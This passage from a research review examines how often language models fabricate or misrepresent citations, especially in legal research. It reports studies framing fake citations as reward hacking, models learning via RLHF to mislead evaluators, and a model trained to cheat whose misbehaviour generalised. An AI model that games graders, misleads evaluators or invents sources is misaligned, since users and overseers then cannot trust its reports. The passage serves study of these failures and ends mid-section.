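Legal publishers have marketed retrieval as the solution to these errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial products in spring 2024. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only articles on legal practice written by the company's own lawyers.

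The researchers wrote or adapted 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not choose questions on which the products had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about a case. Legally trained graders scored every answer by hand. A second grader independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the first 85% of the time.

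An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave correct information without citing a source.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

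All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. The low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading, though, because it gave few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's product also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. These rates are per answer, so they can't be compared directly with rates of fabricated citations.

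In most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues describe, the products misread real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it attributed a position on virtual property to a court when, according to the opinion, the defendant had announced it. Lexis+ AI relied on a California precedent and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overturned that precedent.

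Retrieval did not eliminate invention. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI gave a real case by a different judge, an unpublished ruling that only one later opinion outside the same litigation had cited. A model without retrieval might have invented a case, which a reader could have exposed with a single search. A search would find the case Lexis+ AI gave, so the reader has to open the ruling and check who wrote it to catch the error.

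Retrieval therefore removes many of the errors that a quick lookup would catch but leaves the misrepresentations. A larger share of the remaining errors will then take more work to check, even if the model makes no more of these errors than before. This is one way errors could become concentrated where checking takes more work, even if the difficulty of checking caused none of them.

The test provides less evidence about obscure sources. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about particular jurisdictions and recent changes, but they were also common on ordinary bar exam questions. The products have changed since 2024, though misreadings evidently still reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

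### Eight versions of ChatGPT

In the same paper as their work on automated citation checkers, Liu and colleagues tested how often models invent cases while drafting legal documents, which neither of these tests measures. They collected real court filings that contained fabricated citations, reconstructed the kind of prompt that would have produced each one, and gave the resulting 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. In one prompt, the task is to write an objection for a plaintiff whom a judge has refused permission to sue without paying court fees. The prompt includes details of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

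The versions ranged from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and each had at some point been the default for free users. Together they produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if the case was invented or if its name and number did not match. They did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments.

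The GPT-3.5 versions fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, which dates from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (P = .001).

Measuring rates this low required access to Westlaw. CourtListener lacked about 10% of the real cases in the older briefs. If it lacked the same share here, counting every failed lookup as a fabrication would have given GPT-4o a rate of about 11% instead of 1.23%.

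The prompts may make the rates higher than in ordinary use, because each came from a filing in which a model had already gone wrong. They may also favor some model versions, depending on which ones the original filers used. Even a low rate per citation can leave many documents with at least one fabrication. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. If fabrications were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 53% chance of containing at least one at GPT-5.1's rate, compared with 13% at GPT-4o's. In practice they probably cluster, which would lower both figures.

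### More obscure cases, fewer fabrications

Liu and colleagues also counted how often other opinions had cited the cases that each model named. The median was over 500 citations for GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark cases, and as low as 105 for GPT-4o.

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the cases became more obscure while fabrication fell by about 95%. This appears to contradict Dahl and colleagues, who found in their test that each model made more mistakes on obscure cases.

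Both can be true, because the overall rate depends on what a model tries to cite as well as how often each kind of attempt fails. If a model directs a share *s* of its citations at lesser-known cases and fabricates a fraction *r* of those, and a fraction *q* of the ones it directs at landmarks, then its overall fabrication rate is

*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model tries to cite lesser-known cases 20% of the time, and fabricates 65% of those citations and 15% of the others. Its overall fabrication rate is 25%. A newer model tries to cite lesser-known cases 60% of the time but fabricates only 2% of those citations and 0.2% of the others, for an overall rate of about 1.3%. Both models fabricate more often when citing lesser-known cases, and the newer one cites more of these cases because it has learned more of them.

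A comparison between models therefore cannot show whether any one of them is more likely to fabricate when a case is obscure. It does show that the risk isn't fixed, because better recall can outweigh a shift toward obscure cases, at least over this range. A case cited in 105 opinions is less famous than a landmark but hardly obscure, and the median gives little information about how the models handled cases with two or three citations.

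The citation counts also leave out the invented cases, so the experiment can't show whether those were attempts at obscure cases, garbled landmarks or something else. A mismatched citation doesn't settle this either, because its number leads to a different case from the one the model was trying to name.

Fabrication may have made GPT-3.5 appear to favor landmark cases more than it did. If most of its attempts to cite minor cases produced fabricated citations, those attempts would have dropped out of the count. At the extreme, if the fabricated quarter of its citations were all attempts at cases more obscure than any real case it cited, the median attempt would fall at the 33rd percentile of the real cases instead of the 50th. That could lower the figure of 500 considerably. For GPT-4o, with 1.23% fabricated, the correction would be tiny.

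Obscurity is a weaker explanation for the later rise to 6.57%. A version of GPT-4o had the lowest median, so the real cases that GPT-5.1 cited were, if anything, better known. Newer versions did write more citations per document, and a model that cites more authorities may run out of ones it can cite accurately, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Models since GPT-5.1

Several newer legal tests exist, but none repeats the drafting experiment, and they measure different kinds of error.

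Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models without retrieval in *LegalCiteBench*, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both slightly older than GPT-5.1. The researchers described the situation in a real court opinion and asked each model for the cases the court had cited. Every model scored below 7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the court's citations the model found with how many of the model's citations were on the court's list.

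The score can count a real case as a miss even when a lawyer could reasonably cite it on the same point, so that result does not mean that the models fabricated the rest. Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate" above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, but this is the share of low-scoring answers that named any specific case, real or not, so it mainly shows that the models seldom declined. Telling the models not to guess made some small ones decline more often. Llama 3.1 8B then declined 37% of the time and Mistral 7B less than 2%, and neither became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

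The contrast with Liu and colleagues' experiment is still informative, because a model that drafts a brief can choose cases it remembers, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for particular cases, many of which the model may barely have seen. The tests on scientific papers by Niimi and by Zhong and colleagues differ in the same way. A low fabrication rate in free drafting may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model fabricates when a user insists on an authority for a narrow point, from one state's courts, in the last two years.

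*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 250 legal questions, mostly taken from Magesh and colleagues, and on questions about medical guidelines, research papers and programming. The models had to support their claims with citations over several turns of conversation. An automated judge then looked up each source to check whether it existed and whether it supported the claim.

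Opus 4.5 failed on an average of about 60% of claims across all four subjects without web search and about 30% with it. Even with search, the models often cited a suitable source for details it did not contain. Magesh and colleagues found the same kind of error in the commercial legal tools. However, the averages cover much more than law and combine fabrication with misrepresentation.

Demir tested more recent but mostly small models on whether they notice when the correct holding is missing. In each item, the model reads a passage from an opinion that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed, and chooses the correct holding from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as a sixth option.

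When no listed holding was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one 38% of the time, the lowest rate among the six ordinary language models. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, did so 86% of the time. These rates may partly reflect the settings, since the models ran with as little reasoning as each allowed. A specialized model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, chose a wrong holding 30% of the time. But it also answered "none of these" on 26% of the items that did contain the correct holding. Every option was a real holding, so the test measures misrepresentation and doesn't directly measure how often models invent cases.

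The newest test that counts invented citations, *NitiBench+* (2026), concerns statutes. It checked citations to Thai law against a collection of Thai statutes. The best models almost never invented a citation, even from memory. Some small open models invented many, with rates of up to 23.8% in a family of Thai models with 8 billion parameters. Across all 33 models, about four in five invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

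Thai statutes are presumably a small part of what most developers train on, so the low rates suggest that strong models can learn fairly obscure material well. But statutes are easier to cite than cases. A country has a limited number of laws, and courts and commentators cite the same ones repeatedly. Sections are also numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses "section 112" of a long law will usually hit a section that exists. The guess would count as real even if the section concerned something else. A guessed volume and page in a case reporter is much less likely to match the name beside it.

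Most of the American cases used in the tests are free to read. Dahl and colleagues sampled cases published in the main federal reporters, and both Chen and colleagues and Demir used opinions from Harvard's free collection. Trial-court orders available only by subscription, which are among the most expensive rulings to check, rarely appear. Liu and colleagues' experiment may include some, because the citations came from the models, and they note that newer models cite more niche cases missing from free databases.

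Someone could therefore sort those 8,000 citations by whether each gives a printed reporter or only a Westlaw or Lexis number, and compare the fabrication rates. Every citation, including the invented ones, has one form or the other, and all of them have already been verified. A higher rate among the Westlaw and Lexis numbers would show that fabrications concentrate where checking requires a subscription. It would not show why, since a model might tend to attach such numbers to cases it has made up.

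## Lack of knowledge or unchecked reward: theory and a direct experiment

Obscure sources are usually also slow for a grader to look up. The tests on papers and court cases therefore can't show whether a model invents such sources because it has learned too little about them or because its training rewarded citations that nobody checked. Theorists have worked out parts of both explanations, and a recent experiment compared the same models before and after post-training to look for the effect of reward.

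### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a language model generates false statements after pretraining and before any post-training. The limit covers arbitrary facts, such as the page on which a law reporter prints a particular case. Unlike the answer to a sum, these facts cannot be derived from a rule.

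The limit depends mainly on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Statisticians use this share, called the Good–Turing estimate, to judge how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species.

Kalai and Vempala's limit is tightest for a calibrated model, which here means roughly one that generates facts about as often as they occur in ordinary writing. If a fifth of the citations in the training text are to rulings that appear only once, about a fifth of the citations lawyers write next will be to rulings the model has never seen. About a fifth of a calibrated model's own citations will also be to rulings absent from its training text. The model can't use that text to distinguish real unseen rulings from the far larger number of plausible inventions, so nearly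 all of these citations will be false.

In the simplest version of the result, which assumes that all unseen facts are equally likely to be true, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

*H* ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 × *F*/*W* − 7/√*n*

Here *H* is the rate at which the model generates false facts, *M* is the share of facts that appear once, and *C* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. *F* is the number of true facts, *W* is the number of plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents.

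As an example with invented numbers, if a million documents each cite one trial-court ruling and 200,000 of those rulings appear only once, *M* is 20%. If there are a million plausible false rulings for every real one, the third term subtracts 0.03 percentage points and the last term 0.7, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 19.3% of the rulings it cites. If the million citations are instead to Supreme Court cases, and only 5,000 of those cases appear once, *M* is 0.5%. The lower limit is then below zero, so the theory doesn't require the model to invent any cases.

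The theory therefore predicts more fabrication for kinds of source that people seldom mention. Kalai and Vempala do not think it explains invented journal articles, because authors publish to advertise their work, and even an uncited paper usually appears on CVs, institutional web pages and several indexes. Very recent papers may be an exception. For older papers, they suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

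They may be too optimistic about the least-cited papers, since Zhong and colleagues rarely found such papers in two open training corpora. Nobody publicizes a trial-court order or a letter in an archive, so these may fit the theory better than articles do. But the theory covers only facts that could appear in training data, so it excludes a letter that no digitized text has ever mentioned.

The theory also allows a model to fabricate less by becoming less calibrated. In the trial-court example, a miscalibration of 15 percentage points would lower the limit from 19.3% to 4.3%. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated a model by shifting probability toward facts it had learned well, and hallucination fell. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in their simulations, hallucination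 also varied with the novelty of the training data, as Kalai and Vempala predicted.

### Scores that reward a guess

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that it often fails to because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore gets a higher score than one that knows the same things but declines.

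One of their examples is a piece of grey literature, Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. When asked for its title, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and a different university. All the titles and years were wrong.

In a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) proposed scoring a correct answer as +1, an expression of uncertainty as 0 and an error as a negative number. If an error costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is positive only if

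*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold is zero, so any guess raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

This problem arises even when the grader has the answer key. If it causes fabrication, models should invent more wherever they are unsure, which again means when dealing with obscure sources, whether or not those sources are hard to check.

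### When an unchecked citation pays

The cost of checking matters once a grader has no answer key and must decide whether to look a citation up. A simple illustration, not taken from any of these papers, shows how. Suppose an unchecked citation earns *b*, a fabrication that the grader catches costs *L*, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. If the grader checks with probability *q*, an invented citation earns (1 − *q*)*b* − *qL* on average. Fabricating therefore beats abstaining when

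*q* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

With *b* = 1 and *L* = 4, the threshold is 20%. If graders look up half of the Supreme Court cases but only 5% of unreported trial-court orders, inventing an order raises the expected reward, but inventing a Supreme Court case does not.

Usually a model has some chance *p* of naming a real source, which leaves the grader no fabrication to catch. If a real citation also receives reward *b*, citing increases the expected reward when (1 − *p*)*q* < *b* / (*b* + *L*). For an obscure source that is hard to look up, the model is more likely to be wrong but the grader is less likely to notice, so the incentive to cite could be stronger or weaker.

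Reward can concentrate fabrication on hard-to-check sources only if graders check some kinds of source more than others and the model learns which kinds they check. Graders who counted citations without looking any up would encourage fabrication of every kind of source equally.

### Nine hundred questions, before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the reward explanation directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure, as when an answer looks well sourced but isn't. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

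The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about obscure ones, and 100 are about works that do not exist. The well-known academic papers have at least 1,000 citations, and the obscure ones have 2 to 49. In law, the well-known cases come from the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, and the obscure ones are district court opinions cited by 2 to 49 later documents. Naboulsi made up the non-existent works and searched four databases to check that nothing similar existed.

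The models had to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, because the test needs versions from before post-training and developers of closed models do not offer those. Naboulsi used three models, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). For each there were four checkpoints, or saved versions from successive stages of training:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text
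- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers
- the model after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- the final release

Each of the twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts. One prompt was the question alone. Another added a request for at least two academic citations, a third added a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the last added a request for at least three detailed paragraphs with no mention of sources. This produced 43,200 answers, all written without web search.

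Naboulsi then checked the citations using databases and an automated judge. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and as clean if it cited nothing. Naboulsi left out the few answers whose only citations were unresolved.

### The effect of asking for citations

Asking the post-trained checkpoints for citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%, as estimated by a statistical model. The raw shares were 39.5% without the request and 68.9% with it. The increase appeared in all three fields.

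The size of the increase depends on a correction. The original plan counted a citation as real if the databases matched it to a real work, but a hand check of 20 matched citations found that 8 were fabricated, so Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 matched citations. Under the original plan, the rate would have risen from 32% to 57%, still a large increase.

In the base models, the same request lowered the rate from 9% to 0.8%. They mostly stopped citing anything, so the drop doesn't mean they became more honest. Across all four prompts, only 5% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final release.

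Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a base and a post-trained Qwen2.5 model, each with 72 billion parameters. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the rise in the post-trained models was almost the same, from 35% to 75%. But the Qwen base model behaved like a post-trained one, rising from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi does not know why.

Answer length alone does not explain why requests for citations increase fabrication. When post-trained models were asked for several paragraphs, their fabrication rate was about 45%, some 28 percentage points lower than when they were asked for citations (13 points under the original plan).

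Some of the increase comes from the number of citations, because an answer with more citations is more likely to contain at least one fabrication, as with the legal drafts that Liu and colleagues tested. When Naboulsi held the number of citations constant across the fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio for post-trained versus base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28.

Models may also fabricate more because post-training has trained them to follow instructions. A model that is asked for two citations and cannot produce any real ones can comply only by inventing them, so it may do so even if no grader ever rewarded an invented source. The experiment cannot rule out this explanation.

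### Obscure works

The registered hypothesis was that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on obscure works, which exist but which a model probably hasn't memorized. The fabrication rate on obscure works, as estimated by the statistical model, rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but the odds of fabrication rose no more steeply than on well-known works. Each stage of post-training multiplied those odds by about 2.4 for well-known works, and the multiplier for obscure works was 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

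With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance rose to 83% and the estimate fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction.

This null result concerns the slope, which is how much post-training changes the fabrication rate. Models could still fabricate more often on obscure works than on well-known ones. If post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by ten for both, the slopes would be equal on the odds scale. A rate of 5% for well-known works would rise to about 34%, and a rate of 10% for obscure works would rise to about 53%.

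The raw rates show that the level does differ. They combine the twelve original checkpoints, including the three base models:

| Prompt | Well-known works | Obscure works | Non-existent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Asks for citations | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Prefers uncertainty to a wrong citation | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Asks for a long answer | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

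When asked only the question, models fabricated nearly twice as often on obscure works as on well-known ones, which fits the lack-of-knowledge explanation. Asking for citations as well narrowed the gap to 6 points, perhaps because a model that recalled the well-known work still had to supply a second source and invented one.

Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced fabrication most on the questions they were least able to answer. The rate fell by 41 points for non-existent works, 21 for obscure works and 5 for well-known ones. (Naboulsi writes that it fell most for obscure works, but these figures show a larger fall for non-existent ones.) The instruction gave the models no new knowledge, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They could evidently hold back where they knew least, but often didn't without the instruction, as one would expect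 if scoring had taught them to guess.

Results in the appendix also suggest that the slopes are equal partly because they average over prompts with opposite effects. In the statistical model of prompts for the twelve checkpoints, when the prompt was the question alone, post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication about twice as much for obscure works as for well-known ones (P < .001). When the prompt favored uncertainty, post-training multiplied the odds for obscure works only about a fifth as much as for well-known ones. Neither comparison was among the registered tests, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the first matches the reward hypothesis's prediction and should be tested again on other models.

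### Evidence for and against reward

Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The share of OLMo's answers that contained a fabrication was 3% in the base model, 34% after supervised fine-tuning, and 49% both after preference training and in the final release. Both Llama models followed the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and no grader scores what it writes, so an unchecked reward cannot directly explain the increase at that stage. It could explain some of the further increase during preference training, which was 12 to 16 percentage points in each model.

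Fabrication also varied with model size. The final Llama release with 70 billion parameters fabricated in 41% of its answers and the 8-billion version in 53%, although both had the same post-training recipe. Larger models generally remember more, so this difference favors lack of knowledge as the explanation.

To find out whether a careless grader would favor fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues seemed, without checking whether the cited works existed. Given an OLMo base answer and a post-trained answer to the same question, the model ranked the post-trained one higher 86% of the time.

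Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, it preferred the post-trained answer only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. A grader that rewards answers for having more sources would therefore favor the models that fabricate more. But the test does not show that any developer used such a grader, and rewarding quantity does not specifically encourage a model to invent sources that are hard to check.

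Naboulsi also trained a classifier on the internal activity of the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Given one fabricated and one real citation, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Developers could use this citation signal, like the one Zhong and colleagues found for a paper's fame, to make models decline more often, but it doesn't show that a model recognizes its own inventions.

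The study leaves out many of the sources that are hardest to check. Naboulsi excluded state courts because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete, so a case made up for the test might have matched a real one. The study includes only reported federal trial-court opinions, which leaves out rulings like *Alamar Ranch*. Even so, about 9% of the legal citations stayed unresolved, compared with less than 0.2% in the other fields. Naboulsi did not count these as fabricated, so the legal fabrication rates may be too low. The study distinguishes obscure works from well-known ones by how often they are cited, and it does not compare free works with paywalled ones.

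The study tested no closed commercial models and none larger than 72 billion parameters, so its fabrication rates may not apply to current chatbots. Naboulsi was the only person who labeled citations by hand. In one of those hand checks, 12 of 60 citations that the automated judge had classified as fabricated were not. The differences between prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Training that changes the reward

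Naboulsi compared finished models and did not change how anyone trained them. Other researchers have studied training itself, though not with citations.

Naboulsi describes Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as the closest earlier result. Wen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training based on people's ratings, learned to mislead the people evaluating them, although nobody had trained them to do so. If raters mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one, training can make such answers more common. The same could happen with invented citations that look real.

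In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Naboulsi, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because it could score well on them by cheating. The resulting misbehavior spread far beyond those tasks. Naboulsi suggests, only as an interpretation, that fabrication may be a similarly general habit, which would explain why it increased on well-known works too. If so, unchecked rewards could increase fabrication without concentrating it where checking is difficult.

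### Training with search

Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, offer another explanation of how training might encourage invented references. They collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems and gave 90 of them to eight open-weight models without internet access. The models were four pairs, each an older and a newer model from the same developer. An automated agent then searched the web for every source the models mentioned in their reasoning and answers.

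| Older and newer model | Mentions of sources per response | Fake mentions per response | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

Every newer model mentioned more sources than its predecessor and produced more fake ones. The fake share roughly doubled for DeepSeek and more than doubled for Kimi. It stayed level for the smaller Qwen pair and dropped for the larger pair. Across the four pairs, the newer models mentioned about 5.6 times as many sources and produced about 5 times as many fakes, so most of the increase in fakes came from mentioning more sources.

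Son and colleagues conjecture that this is a side effect of training models to search. Developers now often give a model search tools during post-training and reward it for supporting its claims with the documents it finds. Without those tools, the model may keep citing sources and invent the references it would otherwise have retrieved. Son and colleagues call this a hypothesis because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and much else.

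The same habit might matter when a model has search tools but the source is offline or behind a paywall. The search would then fail where a reader would also struggle to check, and the model might invent a reference instead. Son and colleagues did not test this.

### Guessing when a model does not know

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has separate measures for how much a model knows and how often it guesses. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions a model guesses on among those it cannot answer correctly. A model that knows more will have fewer questions it cannot answer correctly, but it can still guess on most of them.

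For example, according to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right, the highest score at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. It therefore answered more than a third of all the questions incorrectly and declined very few.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations as avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. An overall rate does not show whether GPT-5.5 guessed more often on questions whose answers are hard to look up.

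### Telling a model that someone will check

No model in these experiments was told whether anyone would check its citations. The closest experiments changed what the prompt said about uncertainty or unfinished work. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions with different instructions about abstaining, according to their published code. Son and colleagues gave a Qwen model 500 mathematics problems and told it to attempt each one and state which steps it had not resolved. The share of responses with fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%.

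A direct test could be to ask a model each question twice, telling it once that a librarian will look up every source and once that nobody will. The questions should call for both free and paywalled sources with similar citation counts. If the warning reduced fabrication, that would show that the model's behavior depends on what it is told about checking. If the warning made no difference, rewarding unchecked answers during training could still be the cause, because the resulting habit might persist regardless of the prompt.

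To find out whether costly checking causes fabrication, researchers would need to change the reward. They could post-train three copies of one base model, each with a different grader. The first grader would look up every citation, the second would only count citations, and the third would look up only freely available sources. If the third model invented more paywalled sources than free ones, and the first did not, the cost of checking would be a cause of fabrication and not just a reason that people miss it.

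## Legislative history, grey literature, archives and paywalled text: case reports and small tests

Researchers have tested models mainly on journal articles, court decisions and statutes, because databases can usually show whether a citation to them is real. No published test appears to compare these sources with committee reports, working papers or archival records. Most of the evidence on the sources that are harder to check comes from court rulings, news stories and library notices, which show that models invent such material but not how often.

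Even tests of statutes can leave out citations that are hard to check. *NitiBench+*, the benchmark of Thai law, doesn't count a citation when its collection of statutes cannot settle whether the law exists. This applies to amending acts, to ministerial regulations, to royal decrees missing from the collection, and to sections of repealed laws whose text it lacks. The rule keeps real decrees from being counted as invented, but invented decrees would probably go uncounted too, so the near-zero fabrication rates for the best models apply mostly to ordinary statutes.

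### Invented quotations from a parliamentary speech

The clearest case involving legislative history comes from Australia. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* (2025), Justice James Elliott of the Supreme Court of Victoria asked the lawyers whether he had the power to remand a child in a youth justice facility, which the statute did not expressly grant. The defence and prosecution filed a joint submission that quoted two documents about the statute's background, a Victorian Law Reform Commission report and the second reading speech, in which a minister explains a bill to parliament. According to LEAP Legal Software, the speech was for a 1997 bill on mental impairment and unfitness to be tried.

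*Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (Meredith, 2025) reproduces the judge's account of a submission that cited nonexistent cases and included fictitious quotations from a speech and a report. The speech and the report are real, so the false quotations from them are misrepresentations.

The defence had checked the first citations, found them accurate and assumed the later ones were too. The prosecution had not checked the document because it agreed with the conclusion. The problem came out only when Elliott's staff could not find some of the material and asked for copies. Euronews (2025) reports that the errors delayed the case by a day.

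The revised submission then cited legislation that did not exist, as well as a provision that parliament had supposedly added to the Act and later repealed. An invented repealed provision is harder to expose than an invented section of a law in force, because readers would not expect to find it in the current Act. To confirm that it never existed, they would have to check the Act's earlier versions or the laws that amended it.

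The case does not show that models misquote speeches more often than judgments, since the submission misquoted both. The false quotations from the speech may also have been noticed only because the invented cases made the court suspicious of the whole document. Larger collections of court rulings don't help much either. Damien Charlotin's database of AI errors in court labels errors by type, such as fabricated case law, but doesn't appear to have a label for legislative history.

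Lawyers also fail to check sources that are free to look up. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes a junior solicitor who asked an AI tool what the insolvency rules said. The tool produced false text for Rule 12.37(5), suggesting that courts had an express power to release outgoing liquidators. The answer apparently came with a warning that it might be inaccurate. Nobody at the firm checked the text against the rules, which are free online, before it reached the court.

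### Trap questions

In a small test described in *You're right to be skeptical!*, law librarians McLaren and Rowe (2025) gave several AI applications a citation to a nonexistent court case. Some flagged the case as fictitious, while others wrote convincing but false accounts of it, occasionally citing real cases or legislation in support. A similar test for legislative history could ask about a committee report on a bill that never had one.

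*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR, includes trap questions of this kind for statutes, where the right answer is that no such provision exists. It also poses the same legal questions in Arabic and English. This helps separate lack of knowledge from difficulty of checking, because the language of a question may affect how well a model can answer it, but the provision is equally easy to look up either way.

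### A hearing that never took place

Models can also make false statements about legislative history because the official record is wrong. *When Congress Hallucinates* (Marci Harris, 2026) describes a hearing on public access to legislative data that a U.S. House subcommittee had scheduled for July 1, 2026. The House canceled its votes the day before, members left town, and the subcommittee postponed the hearing. Google's AI-generated answer still described the hearing in the past tense, named witnesses who had not testified, and linked to a video that did not exist. Another AI tool, with live access to the web, wrongly confirmed that the hearing had taken place.

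Both tools relied on reputable pages. C-SPAN, the television network that covers Congress, had automatically published a program page the day before, titled "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies". The committee's site still listed the hearing under its original date on July 7. Harris, a former congressional staffer, also struggled to find out what had happened.

The correction was public all along. Staff of the House Clerk had posted a notice of postponement at 5:02 p.m. the day before the hearing, in a separate repository of committee documents. Readers could reach it only through the repository's calendar and an easily missed "view more" link. The official data file sat behind a download button that worked only in a live browser session. The file had a web address, but the page did not show it. Harris originally wrote that it had none, and corrected this on July 10. The data service of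 Congress.gov, the official legislative website, also carried the change, but only for registered users.

Harris argues that the AI tools did not hallucinate, because they repeated what was on official and reputable pages. That is fair for the C-SPAN page but less convincing for the committee's page, because a listing for July 1 shows only that a hearing was planned. The tools seem to have added the claim that it took place.

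The case fits neither fabrication nor misrepresentation well, but it suggests one possible reason errors might concentrate where checking is difficult. The same badly placed notice misled the tools and made their mistake hard to catch. Missing index entries may have had a similar effect for the newest papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's test.

### Bill summaries

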